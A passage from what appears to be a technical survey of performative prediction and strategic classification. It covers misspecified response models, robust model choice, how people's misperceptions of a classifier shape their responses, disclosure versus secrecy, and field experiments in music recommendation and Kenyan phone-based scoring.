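where A is a person's action. The model can change the distribution of actions, D_A, but not the features and outcomes of people who take a given action. With two actions, the employer records the share of workers who train at various cutoffs and fits an increasing curve that relates this share to the gain from training. If it cannot see who trained, it can infer the share from test results. For example, if a test flags 90% of skilled workers and 20% of unskilled ones, and it flags 48% of all workers, then 40% must be skilled.

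The number of parameters in the hiring model does not affect how hard this curve is to learn. Bracale and colleagues show that the total excess performative risk over M deployments grows roughly as M^(3/4) for a general increasing curve. For the search method by Jagadeesan and colleagues, the rate is M^((d+1)/(d+2)), where d can be as large as the number of parameters. With d = 10 and M = 10,000, the average excess risk per deployment is 0.10 at the first rate and 0.46 at the second, ignoring constants and logarithms. Part of this advantage comes from prior knowledge, since the method by Bracale and colleagues requires the employer to know how scores depend on skill and to have a formula for the gain from training.

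Because costs vary at random, this approach can also describe people who do not all calculate their best response. The share who train can be any increasing function of the assumed gain. But if workers trained more whenever the cutoff rose, more would train at 0.8 than at 0.2, and no distribution of costs could fit the data, because the assumed gain is the same at both cutoffs.

The assumption also fails if some unskilled workers cram for the test, because their scores change without a change in skill. The employer could treat cramming as a third action. But Bracale and colleagues note that if the action includes a person's final features and outcome, every distribution map satisfies their assumption, which then no longer reduces what the employer has to learn.

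### What the wrong statistic costs

A wrong statistic can fit all the data collected so far and still lead to a bad decision. In the traffic example, suppose half the drivers travel at rush hour, and the side road then takes 10 + 40r minutes, where r is the share of rush-hour drivers sent down it. The navigation company thinks the time depends on s, the share of all drivers sent down it. So far, its models have treated rush-hour drivers like everyone else, so r and s have always been equal and the formula 10 + 40s has fitted perfectly. The company then sends all the rush-hour drivers, and nobody else, down the side road. It expects the journey to take 30 minutes, but it takes 50.

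Lin and Zrnic (2024), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, study how much such mistakes worsen the chosen model. They start from the two-stage method of Miller and colleagues, in which the institution fits an assumed form of response and then picks the model with the lowest calculated risk, but they allow the assumed form to be wrong.

The calculated risk can be wrong for two reasons. Statistical error comes from having limited data to fit the response. Misspecification is the error that would remain with unlimited data, because the assumed form does not contain the true response. Lin and Zrnic measure each by its largest effect on the calculated risk of any permitted model, and prove that

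excess risk ≤ 2 × (misspecification error + statistical error),

where excess risk is how much worse the chosen model is than the performatively optimal one. Suppose the two errors add up to 0.03 and the chosen model has a calculated risk of 0.20. Its true risk is at most 0.23. The optimal model's calculated risk is at least 0.20, since the institution chose the lowest, so its true risk is at least 0.17. The difference is at most 0.06.

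The errors have to be small for every permitted model, including those the institution has not tried. The navigation company's formula was accurate for all the models in its records but wrong for the model the company then chose.

Assuming a simple but wrong form for people's response can still work better than a search that assumes no form. For many assumed forms, statistical error shrinks roughly as 1/√n with n observations, however many parameters the predictive model has. The excess risk of Jagadeesan and colleagues' search shrinks as n^(−1/(d+1)), where d is the number of parameters. With d = 9, halving this risk takes about 1,000 times as much data, while halving the statistical error takes four times as much. The error from assuming the wrong form does not shrink with more data, so the search does better once n is large enough, but few institutions could collect that much data.

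The misspecification may also matter much less than the bound suggests. In an example from Lin and Zrnic, the prediction θ, between 0 and 1, affects the chance that a coin lands heads. The true chance is 0.5 + 0.1θ + 0.1θ², but the institution assumes it is 0.5 + βθ. If the institution tries values of θ spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best fit is β = 0.175, and it deploys θ = 0.6346. The optimal value is 0.6340, so the excess risk is less than one millionth. The bound on the excess risk is much larger, at 0.05, because the assumed response is much less accurate near θ = 1.

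In other cases, the guarantee is weak even when the assumed form is nearly right. If 95% of people respond as assumed, the other 5% respond arbitrarily, and losses lie between −1 and 1, then under Lin and Zrnic's bound misspecification can add as much as 0.2 to the excess risk. Lin and Zrnic also consider a location family in which the institution leaves out one weight that people respond to. If this weight is at most 1, each unit of it shifts the data by 0.1, and the loss changes by at most 1 per unit of data, the bound is again 0.2. More observations do not reduce either figure.

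Lin and Zrnic tested the procedure in two simulations. In one, which used models with 5 or 10 parameters, the data shifted with the parameters and their squares, but they assumed a linear response. The procedure's excess risk quickly levelled off above zero, though it quickly fell towards zero when they removed the squared terms from the true response. Two methods that estimated gradients from deployments improved slowly, and ordinary retraining soon settled on a model worse than the optimum.

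The other simulation had 5,000 people with five features each. The assumed cost of changing features rose with the square of the change, while the true cost rose with the square, the 2.5th power or the cube. The results followed the same pattern. In both simulations, the assumed response had roughly the right shape and depended on the right parameters, so neither tested the navigation company's mistake of using the wrong statistic.

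### Guarding against a wrong response

An institution that doubts its assumed response can choose a model that also does reasonably well under similar responses. Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, consider every distribution map that stays within a distance ρ of the assumed one for every model, and choose the model with the lowest worst-case risk across these maps. They measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which, like the χ² divergence, depends on how much more or less common each kind of case becomes.

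For example, suppose the loss is θz and the assumed response is that z follows a normal distribution with mean 1 + θ and variance 1. With ρ = 0.02, the true mean could be up to 0.2 above or below 1 + θ.

| | θ | Risk if the assumed response is right | Highest risk within ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary choice | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| Robust choice | −0.4 | −0.24 | −0.16 |

The robust choice has a risk 0.01 higher if the assumption is right and 0.01 lower in the worst case. Here it keeps θ closer to zero, where a shift in the mean increases the risk less.

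In practice, the institution can minimise the average of exp(αℓ) instead of the average loss ℓ, which gives more weight to large losses. A larger α corresponds to a larger ρ. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.5 on every case, and another has a loss of 0.1 on 90% of cases and 3 on the rest. The second model has the lower average loss, 0.39. But with α = 1, the average of exp(αℓ) is about 1.65 for the first model and 3.00 for the second, so the robust method selects the first. If the cases with a loss of 3 become slightly more common than expected, the second model's average loss rises, while the first model's stays at 0.5.

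Xue and Sun tested this on credit data with a simulated response. Applicants could change three of nine features by an amount proportional to the model's weights. The institution assumed a response strength of 0.5, but the true strength could be anywhere between 0 and 1. The robust models performed more evenly across this range. Their worst-case advantage was greater when the true strength could be further from the assumed one.

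In a second experiment, the institution had data from three deployments, enough to learn how applicants responded to only two of the nine weights. It assumed that they did not respond to the other seven. The ordinary choice was better when this assumption was correct, but the robust choice had a lower worst-case risk when applicants did respond to the other weights and the response could be moderate or strong. This is a more demanding test than misjudging the strength of a known response, because the institution had left out most of what people could respond to.

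The protection may not cover the true response if ρ is too small, but a ρ that is too large reduces the model's accuracy to guard against unlikely changes. Xue and Sun suggest setting ρ to cover a list of plausible responses, or choosing the value that works best on a small sample from the real setting.

As with the χ² divergence, no finite ρ for the KL divergence covers cases that are impossible under the assumed response. Xue and Sun leave a version based on the earth mover's distance to future work.

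### Searching over the data instead of the parameters

The approaches so far require the institution to specify a statistic or a form of response. In *Performative Prediction with Bandit Feedback*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024) let the institution start from a description of the data instead. They assume that a few numbers φ describe the distribution, as μ does for Izzo and colleagues, but that the institution does not know how φ depends on the model. The institution first looks for the value of φ that would give the lowest risk, and then for a model that produces that value.

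This can make the search easier. Suppose a navigation app can promote the side road with a strength θ between 0 and 1, and the share of drivers who take it is φ = θ². The loss is θ⁴ minus 1 for each driver who takes the side road, so the performative risk is

θ⁴ − θ².

The slope at θ = 0 is zero, so a search that follows the slope does not move from there, even though the risk is lowest at θ ≈ 0.71. In terms of φ, the same risk is φ² − φ, which is convex and slopes downwards at zero, so the search can move directly towards the minimum at φ = 0.5.

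The method searches for a good φ by trying two values on opposite sides of its current guess and moving towards the one with the lower loss. For each value, it runs a second search for a model that produces the desired data. This search deploys models, estimates the KL divergence between the target distribution and the actual one, and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the divergence. It is reliable only if the divergence is convex in those parameters, which is true in the app example but is an additional assumption about how people respond.

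Chen and colleagues also assume that the risk is convex in φ, but at least one of their own examples violates this. In it, a seller sets a price θ and average demand is φ = √θ. The risk is minus the revenue, −θ^(3/2), which equals −φ³ and is not convex for positive φ. Their only experiment is a toy problem in which searching over φ converged faster than searching over θ. It uses a squared error with its sign reversed, so minimizing it favours inaccurate predictions.

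When the assumptions hold, the total excess loss over N people grows roughly as N^(5/6) times the combined number of parameters in the model and the data. This bound is proportional to the number of parameters, whereas in Jagadeesan and colleagues' work, more parameters make the bound grow faster with N. But halving the average excess loss takes about 64 times as many people. Chen and colleagues expect the nested searches to be slow in practice and suggest testing the two values of φ in parallel. The navigation app could not do this with drivers on the same road, because the congestion would depend on both models.

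## Responses to an incomplete or mistaken picture of the model

A driver can follow a navigation app without any idea of how it works. An applicant who wants a better credit score needs some idea of the lender's model, and her idea may be incomplete or wrong. Let w be the function that turns the deployed model θ into the perceived model, which is what people believe θ to be. The data after deployment then follow

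D(w(θ)),

where D is the distribution map for people who know the model exactly. If people have different pictures of the model, the data are a mixture of their responses.

The perceived model, w(θ), is a response statistic only for changes that people make on purpose, not for the effect of interest rates on default. The lender still uses θ to decide, so an applicant who thinks the cutoff is 600 when it is 620 may raise her score to 600, stop there, and be rejected. The lender's errors therefore depend on θ as well as on w(θ), which affects people's features.

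Misperception can weaken the response. Suppose applicants who know the weights θ would move from x to x + cθ, while misinformed applicants move to x + c·w(θ), where w(θ) is what they believe the weights to be. If their beliefs shift by only half of any change in the weights, the sensitivity falls from c to c/2, and retraining may converge where it would otherwise have diverged.

### How noise smooths the response

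Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, showed that when people know a yes-or-no rule perfectly, their responses create abrupt jumps in the data. (The search method by Jagadeesan and colleagues in earlier sections comes from a different paper.) Suppose applicants are spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 1, and each applicant's chance of repaying equals their original position. Applicants will move up by at most 0.2 to be accepted. If the cutoff is 0.6, everyone between 0.4 and 0.6 moves to exactly 0.6 and everyone below 0.4 stays put, which leaves a cluster at the cutoff and a gap just below it. If moving took some applicants more effort than others, the group that moves would change, but they would still stop at 0.6.

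Real data often show no cluster of scores just above a cutoff. In 2003, many American lenders used a credit score of 620 as the cutoff for prime loans, but the distribution of scores shows no jump there. Lenders also used other cutoffs and other information, so this is weak evidence about what applicants knew. In New York's high school exit exams, the distribution did jump at the pass marks while teachers could adjust scores, and the jumps disappeared after reforms in 2012 largely ended the adjustments. Pupils could know the pass mark without being able to hit it exactly, so a smooth distribution may reflect imperfect control as much as imperfect knowledge.

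When people know the model perfectly, stability also depends on all of them responding. In the example, a cutoff of 0.6 is stable if everyone responds, because half the people in the heap repay and the lender has no applicants just below the cutoff to reconsider. Suppose instead that a tenth of applicants never change their features. Those who stay between 0.5 and 0.6 are more likely to repay than not, so the lender does better by lowering the cutoff to 0.5. The other applicants then gather at 0.5, where most of the heap will default, so the lender raises the cutoff again. Retraining raises it in small steps to nearly 0.6, then drops it back to 0.5, and the cycle repeats. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that in this kind of setting no stable cutoff exists for any mixture of people who respond and people who don't, however few don't respond.

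Their alternative, noisy response, assumes that each person perceives

w(θ) = θ + η,

where η is normal noise with standard deviation σ, and then responds as if this were the true model. Some people stop short of the real cutoff and others go past it, so the heap spreads out. For two models θ and θ′, the probability of any event in the data differs by at most ‖θ − θ′‖/(2σ). The reason is that the two populations of perceived models largely overlap, and people with the same features and the same perceived model do the same thing. If σ is 0.1, moving the cutoff by 0.01 can change at most 5% of the data. With perfect knowledge, it moves the whole heap, a fifth of all applicants in the example.

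Even if some people never respond, this smoothness guarantees at least one locally stable model, meaning one that no small change can improve to first order. It is less helpful for showing that retraining converges. If the features lie within a range of width R, the bound implies a sensitivity of at most R/(2σ). When the loss has β = γ, the original theorem then guarantees convergence only if σ is more than R/2, which would mean that people know almost nothing about the cutoff.

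A lender that wrongly assumes all applicants know its rule will also set its cutoff too high. In the example, the best cutoff is 0.7 if everyone knows the rule, since exactly those above 0.5 can reach it. If half the applicants never move, the best cutoff is 0.6. For scores on a single scale, Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that perfect knowledge leads to the highest optimal cutoff among a broad class of responses. The class requires that nobody puts in more effort than acceptance is worth to them, and that lowering the cutoff never causes anyone to lose acceptance. A higher cutoff requires more effort from qualified applicants, and the literature calls this effort social burden.

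### Learning the model from other people

Perceptions may also be wrong in a systematic way, because people infer a secret model from what happened to others. In Germany, a campaign collected people's data in an attempt to reverse-engineer the secret SCHUFA credit score. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study a firm that uses a classifier f but doesn't publish it. Each person sees m examples of other people's features and the firm's decisions, trains her own classifier f̂ on them, and responds to f̂. Let err(f, g) be the firm's error rate when it uses f and people respond to g. The price of opacity is

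err(f, f̂) − err(f, f).

A very small mistake in f̂ can greatly increase the firm's error rate. Suppose qualifications follow a standard normal distribution, people above 0 are qualified, and people will move up by as much as 2 to be accepted. A firm that publishes its rule can set the cutoff at 2, which all qualified people and no one else can reach, and make no errors. If it keeps the rule secret and people think the cutoff is 1.99, qualified people below that point move only to 1.99, and the firm rejects them. Only 0.05% of the original population lies between the two cutoffs, but the error rate rises from zero to about 48%. If people think the cutoff is 2.01, the error rate rises to only 0.4%.

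In a simulation of this case, the price of opacity was about 50 percentage points when people saw very few examples. It levelled off at about 30 points after roughly 100 examples, even though people's estimates were almost perfect by then.

Ghalme and colleagues also give a condition under which secrecy must raise the error rate. Let E be the people who would be accepted if they knew the firm's rule but are rejected if they have to guess it. Secrecy adds an error for each qualified member of E and removes one for each unqualified member. The number it removes cannot exceed the number of errors the firm would make with a public rule, so secrecy must raise the error rate when E's share of the population is more than twice the error rate with a public rule. If E is 20% of the population and the error rate with a public rule is 5%, secrecy raises the error rate by at least 20 − 2 × 5 = 10 percentage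 points. Secrecy can lower the error rate when E contains mostly unqualified people.

The researchers then simulated responses to a secret rule on 20,222 loan requests from the lending platform Prosper, using the platform's risk scores as the true labels. Keeping the rule secret raised the lender's error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants saw few examples, and still by about 4 points when they saw 4,096. The researchers also used the platform's social network to trace what individual users could infer from people they knew. One applicant would have got a loan with her original features, but nearly all her contacts had been refused. She changed her features to avoid refusal, and the simulated lender refused her because of the changes.

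People may have plenty of examples and still be unable to learn part of the model. Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues (2022), in *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning*, consider groups whose members see only one another's features and scores. The score is linear with weights θ. If several sets of weights fit what the group has seen equally well, its members choose the smallest, so that they don't spend effort where they have no evidence of a reward. The result is

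w(θ) = Π_g θ,

where Π_g is the orthogonal projection onto the directions in which the group's features lie.

For example, suppose a score gives savings a weight of 0.6 and payment record a weight of 0.8. In group A, savings and payment record are always equal, in suitable units. Members can tell that one more unit of both adds 1.4 to the score, but not how to divide the 1.4 between the two weights. The smallest weights that fit are 0.7 and 0.7. In group B, nobody has ever borrowed, so everyone's payment record is 0 and members learn only the weight on savings.

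| | True weight | Group A's estimate | Group B's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Payment record | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Gain in true score | 1.00 if informed | 0.98 | 0.36 |

The last row assumes that people raise each feature by its perceived weight, which is the best response when costs are quadratic and equal. Group A is wrong about both weights but still gets almost all of the possible gain, while group B loses most of it. If the lender swapped the two weights, group A's estimate and behaviour would stay the same.

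Bechavod and colleagues treat these changes as real improvements and ask which rule would maximize total improvement. In the example, that rule would put a weight of about 0.88 on savings and 0.47 on payment record, because both groups can see the reward for saving. Group B's improvement would rise from 0.36 to 0.53, while group A's would fall only from 0.98 to 0.95.

Even such a well-meant rule can make one group worse off. In an example from the paper, only the second feature matters for true quality, but the best rule for the total puts a weight of about −0.64 on the first feature and 0.77 on the second. This rule strongly helps one group. The other group sees only the penalty on the first feature, so its members reduce that feature. Changing both features together takes them less effort than changing one alone, so they also reduce the second feature, which lowers their true quality. Bechavod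 and colleagues proved that this cannot happen under the best rule if the effort one group needs to change its features is a fixed multiple of the effort the other needs, though the groups may still improve by very different amounts.

### Prior beliefs and partial disclosure

An institution can also influence what people believe about its model by choosing what to reveal. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* by Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024), people share a prior belief that gives each possible classifier a probability. The institution announces a set of classifiers that must include the real one. People rule out all the others, rescale the remaining probabilities, and choose the features that maximise their chance of acceptance minus the cost of changing their features.

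A truthful but incomplete announcement can be more useful to the institution than silence or full disclosure. Suppose one person has a score of 0 and another has a score of 0.4, and only the second is qualified. The cutoff is 0.5, but people assign a 20% probability to a cutoff of 0.1, 10% to 0.5 and 70% to 0.7. A person gains 1 from being accepted and loses 1 for each unit they raise their score.

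| Announcement | Unqualified person, at 0 | Qualified person, at 0.4 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Moves to 0.7 and gets in | Moves to 0.7 and gets in | 50% |
| "The cutoff is 0.5" | Moves to 0.5 and gets in | Moves to 0.5 and gets in | 50% |
| "The cutoff is 0.1 or 0.5" | Moves to 0.1 and fails | Moves to 0.5 and gets in | 100% |

After the third announcement, people think the cutoff is 0.1 with probability two thirds. For the person at 0, moving to 0.1 is worth 0.67 − 0.1 = 0.57, while moving to 0.5 is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.50. She therefore moves to 0.1 and misses the cutoff. The person at 0.4 moves to 0.5, because it is close enough that being certain of meeting the cutoff is worth the small extra effort.

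Vagueness can also improve accuracy by making people do more than they need to. Suppose people with a score of at least 1 are qualified, the real cutoff is 1.5, and people think every cutoff between 1.2 and 2.4 is equally likely. If the institution reveals the cutoff, everyone above 0.5 gets in, moving up to 1.5 if necessary. If it announces only that the cutoff is between 1.45 and 2, everyone who moves does best by going all the way to 2. This is worth the effort only for people above 1, so the institution accepts exactly the qualified. However, those who would have stopped at 1.5 now move 0.5 further than they need to.

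Cohen and colleagues found a formula for the best announcement when people consider every cutoff in an interval equally likely. They also proved that finding the best announcement is NP-hard for arbitrary priors on a finite list of cutoffs, so no known method is efficient in general. Their model assumes that people take an announcement literally. An applicant who asked why the institution chose to mention 0.1 might guess that the cutoff was 0.5, and the advantage in the first example would disappear.

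Instead of ruling out some models, an institution may give a blurred description of the real one. Avasarala, Wang and Ziani (2025), in *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning*, give each person a signal S = θ + σZ, where Z is standard normal noise. People who take it at face value have w(θ) = S. People who weigh it against a prior belief with mean m and standard deviation v have

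w(θ) = m + b(S − m), with b = v²/(v² + σ²).

The noisier the signal, the smaller b becomes, and the more they rely on what they already believed.

This example has two groups and one feature, whose true weight is 1. Changing the feature by Δ costs Δ²/2 in the first group and Δ² in the second. For people who use a prior, m is 0.5 and v is 2. The table gives the average gain in score minus the cost.

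| Noise σ | Face value, low-cost group | Face value, high-cost group | With a prior, low-cost group | With a prior, high-cost group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 2 | −1.50 | −0.75 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | −49.50 | −24.75 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

People who take a very noisy signal at face value make large, needless changes, and those who can change most easily waste the most. The gap between them and people who find it harder to change therefore grows without limit as the noise increases. The gap stays bounded when people combine the signal with a prior, because they ignore the signal once it becomes noisy enough.

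Avasarala and colleagues conclude that the gap is often smallest at an intermediate level of transparency, but this is a weak reason for an institution to withhold information. In the table, the gap nearly closes at σ = 2 only because neither group gains anything. Whenever one group's costs are a fixed multiple of the other's, the gap is a fixed share of the gain, so it shrinks only when the gain does. Avasarala and colleagues acknowledge that each group does best with full information.

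They also combine their model with that of Bechavod and colleagues by giving each group a prior centred on Π_gθ, which is what its members could have learned from their peers. The difference in beliefs between groups would then disappear if the signal were exact and remain if it were very noisy.

### Responses to past models

People may know exactly what the rule used to be and not know that it has changed. A university, for example, may publish last year's admission cutoffs but not this year's. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, assume that people respond to a weighted average of earlier classifiers. If hₜ is the classifier in round t, the perceived model is

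(hₜ₋₁ + λhₜ₋₂ + λ²hₜ₋₃ + …) / (1 + λ + λ² + …),

where λ is between 0 and 1. When λ is near 0, people look only at the last round, and when it is near 1, they give all past rounds almost equal weight. An institution that stops changing its classifier will eventually face people who know it, so secrecy does its damage during changes.

Suppose a university has long required exam L and now requires exam R, and a qualified applicant can take either but not both. After n rounds of the new rule, R's weight in the average is 1 − λⁿ and L's is λⁿ. With λ = 0.9, applicants keep taking L for seven rounds, and the university wrongly rejects them each time. With λ = 0.99, this lasts 69 rounds.

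Keeping the rule secret can also hide applicants' true features from the institution. Researchers usually assume that people who know the rule and can't meet it leave their features unchanged, so the institution sees their true features and can learn from its mistake. People who are guessing at the rule may change their features anyway. If several kinds of people could end up with the same features, the institution can't tell which kind it rejected.

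Shao and colleagues proved that using a secret classifier instead of a public one multiplies the worst-case number of mistakes by at most about k/(1 − λ), ignoring a logarithmic factor, where k is the largest number of starting points from which people can reach the same features. For λ = 0.9 and k = 10, this multiplier is on the order of 100. They also constructed cases in which the factor 1/(1 − λ) is unavoidable, and separate cases in which the factor k is unavoidable. Their method limits the extra mistakes by keeping each classifier until it has made several mistakes (12 when λ is 0.9), which gives people's beliefs time to adjust.

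These bounds describe the hardest possible sequence of applicants. They also assume that some classifier would make no mistakes if everyone knew it and responded to it. This assumption favours disclosure because it rules out cases in which gaming makes errors unavoidable under any public rule.

### Misjudged weights

People who see a model's weights may still misjudge the features' relative importance. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) study this case in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*. They suggest modeling the misperception with a function from research on how people distort probabilities. With a typical degree of distortion, people perceive weights of 0.8 and 0.2 as about 0.62 and 0.38 if the larger weight comes first in the formula, but as about 0.72 and 0.28 if the smaller one does.

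Suppose the true weights are 0.8 and 0.2, people perceive them as 0.6 and 0.4, and the cutoff is a score of 60. The cost of changing features is the sum of the squared changes. Someone with features x who sees the perceived weights w changes feature i by

(60 − w·x) wᵢ / (w₁² + w₂²),

provided that she thinks she is below the cutoff and the cost is no more than her budget, here 200.

| Starting features | True score | Believed score | What she does | True score afterwards |
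|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50 | 50 | 50 | Goes past the cutoff | 60.8 |
| 48, 58 | 50 | 52 | Stops short of the cutoff | 58.6 |
| 50, 80 | 56 | 62 | Does nothing, expecting to get in | 56.0 |
| 55, 35 | 51 | 47 | Gives up, thinking the cutoff is out of reach | 51.0 |
| 70, 30 | 62 | 54 | Makes changes she didn't need | 68.5 |
| 40, 70 | 46 | 52 | Tries, although the cutoff is out of reach | 54.6 |

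People who are strong in the overrated second feature think they are closer to the cutoff than they are, so they tend to do too little. People who are strong in the first feature make the opposite mistake.

If the firm's rule stays fixed, misperception can never get additional people in. An informed person finds the cheapest way to reach the cutoff, so anyone who can't afford that way can't afford any other. What matters to the firm is who drops out. In the table, these are the second, third and fourth people, who would all have got in with the right weights. If 20 of every 30 such people are qualified, and a good applicant is worth as much as a bad one costs, the firm loses by their confusion. If only 10 are qualified, it gains. Ebrahimi and colleagues state this comparison as a theorem. (The printed conditions for gain and loss are the wrong way round, although their explanation is correct.)

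They also simulated a firm that knew about the misperception and chose its best rule accordingly. It still did worse than it would have with informed applicants. Misperception can separate people whom the firm would want to treat alike. The first two people in the table start with the same true score but end up on opposite sides of the cutoff.

### The argument over disclosure

Cohen and colleagues show that, for scores on a single scale, whether an institution should reveal its cutoff depends on which errors it wants to avoid. If it only wants to avoid accepting unqualified people, saying nothing is never worse than revealing the cutoff. This fits the usual argument for secrecy, that people can't easily game a rule they don't know. If it only wants to avoid rejecting qualified people, revealing the cutoff is best, because people have the strongest reason to reach the cutoff when they know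 it will be enough. A bank worried about defaults and a consumer group worried about unfair refusals can therefore disagree about disclosure even if they agree about how applicants behave.

Ghalme and colleagues argue that a firm that hides its classifier from applicants doesn't know how they will respond. Their price of opacity, however, compares publishing and hiding the same classifier, which the firm designed for people who know it. A firm that could predict people's mistakes would choose a different classifier. In the example with the normal distribution, suppose people always guess that the cutoff is 0.01 lower than it is. A secret cutoff of 0 would then make no errors, because qualified people would get in without any effort and unqualified people would move to −0.01 and fail. But if people guessed 0.01 too high, almost all the unqualified people within reach would move to 0.01 and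 get in, and the error rate would be about 48%. Because the error rate depends so heavily on people's guesses, a secret cutoff is hard to recommend unless the firm has measured those guesses.

The case for disclosure is stronger when people respond by actually improving. Bechavod and colleagues show that if everyone knows the rule and the rule is accurate, no group's quality can fall, however hard it is for its members to change. A self-interested lender may also favor disclosure, since it gets better borrowers. If people respond mainly by gaming, knowing the rule helps them raise their scores without improving.

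Secrecy also favours people with the right contacts. In the Prosper simulation, applicants who saw only a few past decisions did worst. When examples were scarce, the lender rejected about half of the qualified applicants it would have accepted under a public rule.

Whatever an institution publishes, it still needs to know what people believe. Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest asking a sample of people about the rule and using the spread of their answers to estimate σ. This avoids trying out harmful models on the public, but their guarantee is weak. If the true σ is 0.10 and the institution estimates it at 0.11, the chosen cutoff's error rate is only guaranteed to be within 46 percentage points of the lowest possible. A survey also wouldn't show whether people act on the beliefs they report.

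## Experiments on whether people use a model's weights

Experiments can test whether people act on their beliefs about a model by keeping the model fixed and changing what people know about it. The parameters are the same for everyone, so any difference in behaviour comes from those beliefs.

### Knowing what the system tracks

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, ran an experiment with a music player they had built. Each of 750 participants had two listening sessions. In the first, the researchers asked them to behave as they would on their usual music service. In the second, each participant got one of three randomly assigned descriptions of how the system learns what people like. The researchers also told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and told the other half only that the system would use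 their behaviour to learn about people's tastes. The researchers controlled which songs the player recommended, so the descriptions could change only what participants believed.

Participants who were told the system mainly used likes and dislikes clicked those buttons 1.9 times as often as those told it mainly used listening time. A platform that used the second group's records to predict the first group's clicks would underestimate them by about 47%, even though both groups had the same songs and system. The descriptions also affected how much listening time varied from song to song.

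Some participants may have taken the description as a hint about what the researchers wanted. This objection is weaker for the other comparison, between people who expected recommendations and people who did not. Those two groups differed on almost every measure of behaviour, which suggests that people were trying to influence their later recommendations. In a survey after the experiment, nearly half the participants reported doing this on real platforms, for example by ignoring content they liked so that the platform would not show them too much of it.

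A listener who clicks "like" on more of the songs she enjoys gives the platform useful information, so more clicks are not necessarily worse data. In an earlier theoretical paper, *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023) showed that such behaviour can help a platform as long as it keeps its algorithm, but that the data are misleading about how people would behave under a different one.

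The descriptions in the music experiment named the most important signals but gave no weights. People may respond to even less information. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) describe a study by Banerjee and colleagues in Indonesia, in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to underreport owning one by 16% in a later survey. Nobody had shown them a formula, but they apparently guessed that owning a television would make them look too rich for benefits.

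### Knowing the direction of the weights

Such guesses can also be wrong. The largest experiment on this question took place in Kenya, where many lenders score applicants by how they use their phones. For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), a later version of the same work, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. An app recorded more than 1,000 aspects of their phone use, such as how many calls they made and texts they sent. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making real loans, so they paid people according to what the app predicted about them.

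In the first part of the experiment, participants had some weeks with no incentive and others in which the researchers paid them for a single behaviour at a randomly chosen rate, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. People changed the paid behaviours roughly in proportion to the rate. This supports the formula x + cθ from strategic classification, at least for one clearly stated weight. People responded less to penalties than the formula implies.

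How much people changed their behaviour also depended heavily on which behaviour it was. An extra cent per text led to about 24.5 more texts a week, though this estimate is imprecise (standard error 16). An extra cent per person called during working hours led people to call only 0.5 more people. A behaviour with a small weight can therefore change more than one with a large weight if it is much easier to change.

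In the second part, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings if it "guessed" that the participant was, for example, a high earner or an intelligent person. The researchers randomly varied whether the rule was hidden or disclosed. Participants always saw the target and the maximum reward, and when the rule was disclosed they also saw the formula in plain language and could move sliders to see what different behaviour would earn. One rule paid 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent or received in the evening, plus 5 for every 10 calls made. Björkegren and colleagues rounded the weights because people in focus groups had struggled with decimals, and they varied the order of the behaviours between participants. Once participants had seen a disclosed rule for a target, they never got a hidden rule for it.

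The table shows the results for the high-earner challenge. The changes are relative to weeks without incentives.

| | Calls made | Texts sent | Texts received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment per action under the standard rule, in cents | +0.625 | −0.395 | +0.065 |
| Weekly change, rule hidden | −4.7 | +12.5 | +17.4 |
| Weekly change, rule disclosed | +13.7 | −17.5 | −6.5 |

People who had to guess the rule made fewer calls and sent more texts, the opposite of what it rewarded, while people who saw the rule changed both behaviours in the rewarded direction. None of these changes is statistically significant on its own, but the same pattern appears across all the targets. When the rules were hidden, 38.5% of the estimated changes were in the rewarded direction, compared with 75.4% when they were disclosed.

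The researchers assigned disclosure at random, so the difference between hidden and disclosed rules shows that people use the signs of the weights when they can see them. The figure for hidden rules is weaker evidence and does not prove that people guessed wrong, because the weeks without incentives came earlier and phone habits may have changed in the meantime.

It is less clear whether people also use the sizes of several weights at once. Dividing each weight in the table's standard rule by the estimated cost of changing the corresponding behaviour predicts about 11 fewer texts sent, one more call and two more texts received. The observed changes have standard errors between 11 and 19, which are too large to confirm or refute predictions this small.

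The experiment may overstate how well people respond in ordinary life. During enrolment, the researchers discussed with participants how they could change different kinds of phone use. Each rule included at most three behaviours, and participants could use sliders instead of doing the arithmetic themselves. On the other hand, they had only a week to respond, and a determined person can learn even a secret rule. According to a Bloomberg report that Björkegren and colleagues cite, one fraudster used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals for months, worked out its algorithm and took $30,000 in a day.

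### Choosing weights that allow for the response

Björkegren and colleagues also used the first part of the experiment to design rules that anticipate how people respond. Let x be a person's usual behaviour, β the weights, α the base payment and C a matrix of the costs of changing each behaviour. People who know the rule move to x + C⁻¹β, which is the same formula as before with a separate cost for each behaviour. If y is the payment that the researchers would want to make to someone with this person's true characteristics, the robust rule minimises the average of

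(y − α − β·(x + C⁻¹β))².

A standard rule leaves out the term C⁻¹β. This is the two-stage method of Miller and colleagues, but here the response estimates come from real people.

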